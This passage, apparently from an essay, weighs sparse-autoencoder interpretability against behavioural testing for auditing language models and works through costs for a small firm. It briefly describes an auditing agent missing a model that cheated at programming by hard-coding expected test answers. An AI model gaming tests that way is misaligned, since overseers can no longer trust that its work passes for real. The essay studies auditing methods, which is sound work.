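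The agent sometimes failed even when it had a correct clue. On a model that cheated at programming by hard-coding the expected answers to tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was close to the truth, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It made similar mistakes with evidence from outputs. When Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, the agent took this for sycophancy. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which is no longer a recent model, might have made better use of both clues.

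Someone also has to choose which features to examine. At one minute each, reviewing all 2.1 million features in Wang and colleagues' autoencoder would take 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of full-time work. Reviewing their 1,000 candidates would take about 17 hours, but they could narrow the list because they had models known to misbehave. Software can label features faster, though the steering experiments on AxBench suggest such labels are often unreliable.

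An inactive feature is therefore no better a guarantee than a test that finds no failures. The feature's inactivity shows only that one known warning sign is absent, and only if the feature really tracks the fault. Testers observe the harm they are worried about directly, even if they don't see all of it. A feature is an indirect sign, so developers have to check it against the model's behaviour before they can trust it. Interpretability thus depends on testing, but developers can test a model without interpretability.

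That doesn't make the two redundant. Wang and colleagues found that the sparse autoencoder gave them useful hypotheses sooner than simpler ways of studying activations. A developer who tests the hypotheses they get from features would need only some of them to be right, as long as testing is quick.

### What each approach costs a small developer

A greeting-card firm that rents a commercial chatbot to write its poems can test the poems, but it usually can't read the model's activations. Even the best output-based tools in AuditBench require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. A firm that runs an open model has both kinds of access, and it can reuse other people's work. Sheshadri and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that the company Goodfire had already published, and they released their own models and agent. Kelly and colleagues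 published 112 of their questions.

The firm would still need someone who could interpret the results. If it had fine-tuned the model heavily on its own poems, the published features might no longer fit the model. Tests are easier to keep up to date, since the firm can rerun the same requests whenever the model changes.

A method pays for itself when

N × d × C > K

where N is the number of outputs, d is the reduction in the chance that an output is bad, C is the cost of a bad output and K is the cost of the method. Suppose the firm sells a million poems a year and refunds $4 for one in every 1,000, so that bad poems cost it $4,000 a year. Someone paid $30 an hour could read 3,000 poems in a little over eight hours, for about $250, and would expect to find three bad ones. If these led to a better prompt that halved the failures, the firm would save $2,000 a year.

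A specialist who spent a month examining the model's activations might cost $15,000. Even if the specialist eliminated all the remaining failures, it would take seven and a half years to recover the money, so interpretability isn't worth buying for a firm like this.

The company that supplies the model can spread the specialist's cost over all its customers. If 1,000 such firms used the model, preventing 1% of their remaining losses would save them $20,000 in the first year, which is more than the specialist costs. But the specialist would need to find a fault that many of the firms share, and additional testing might find it for less.
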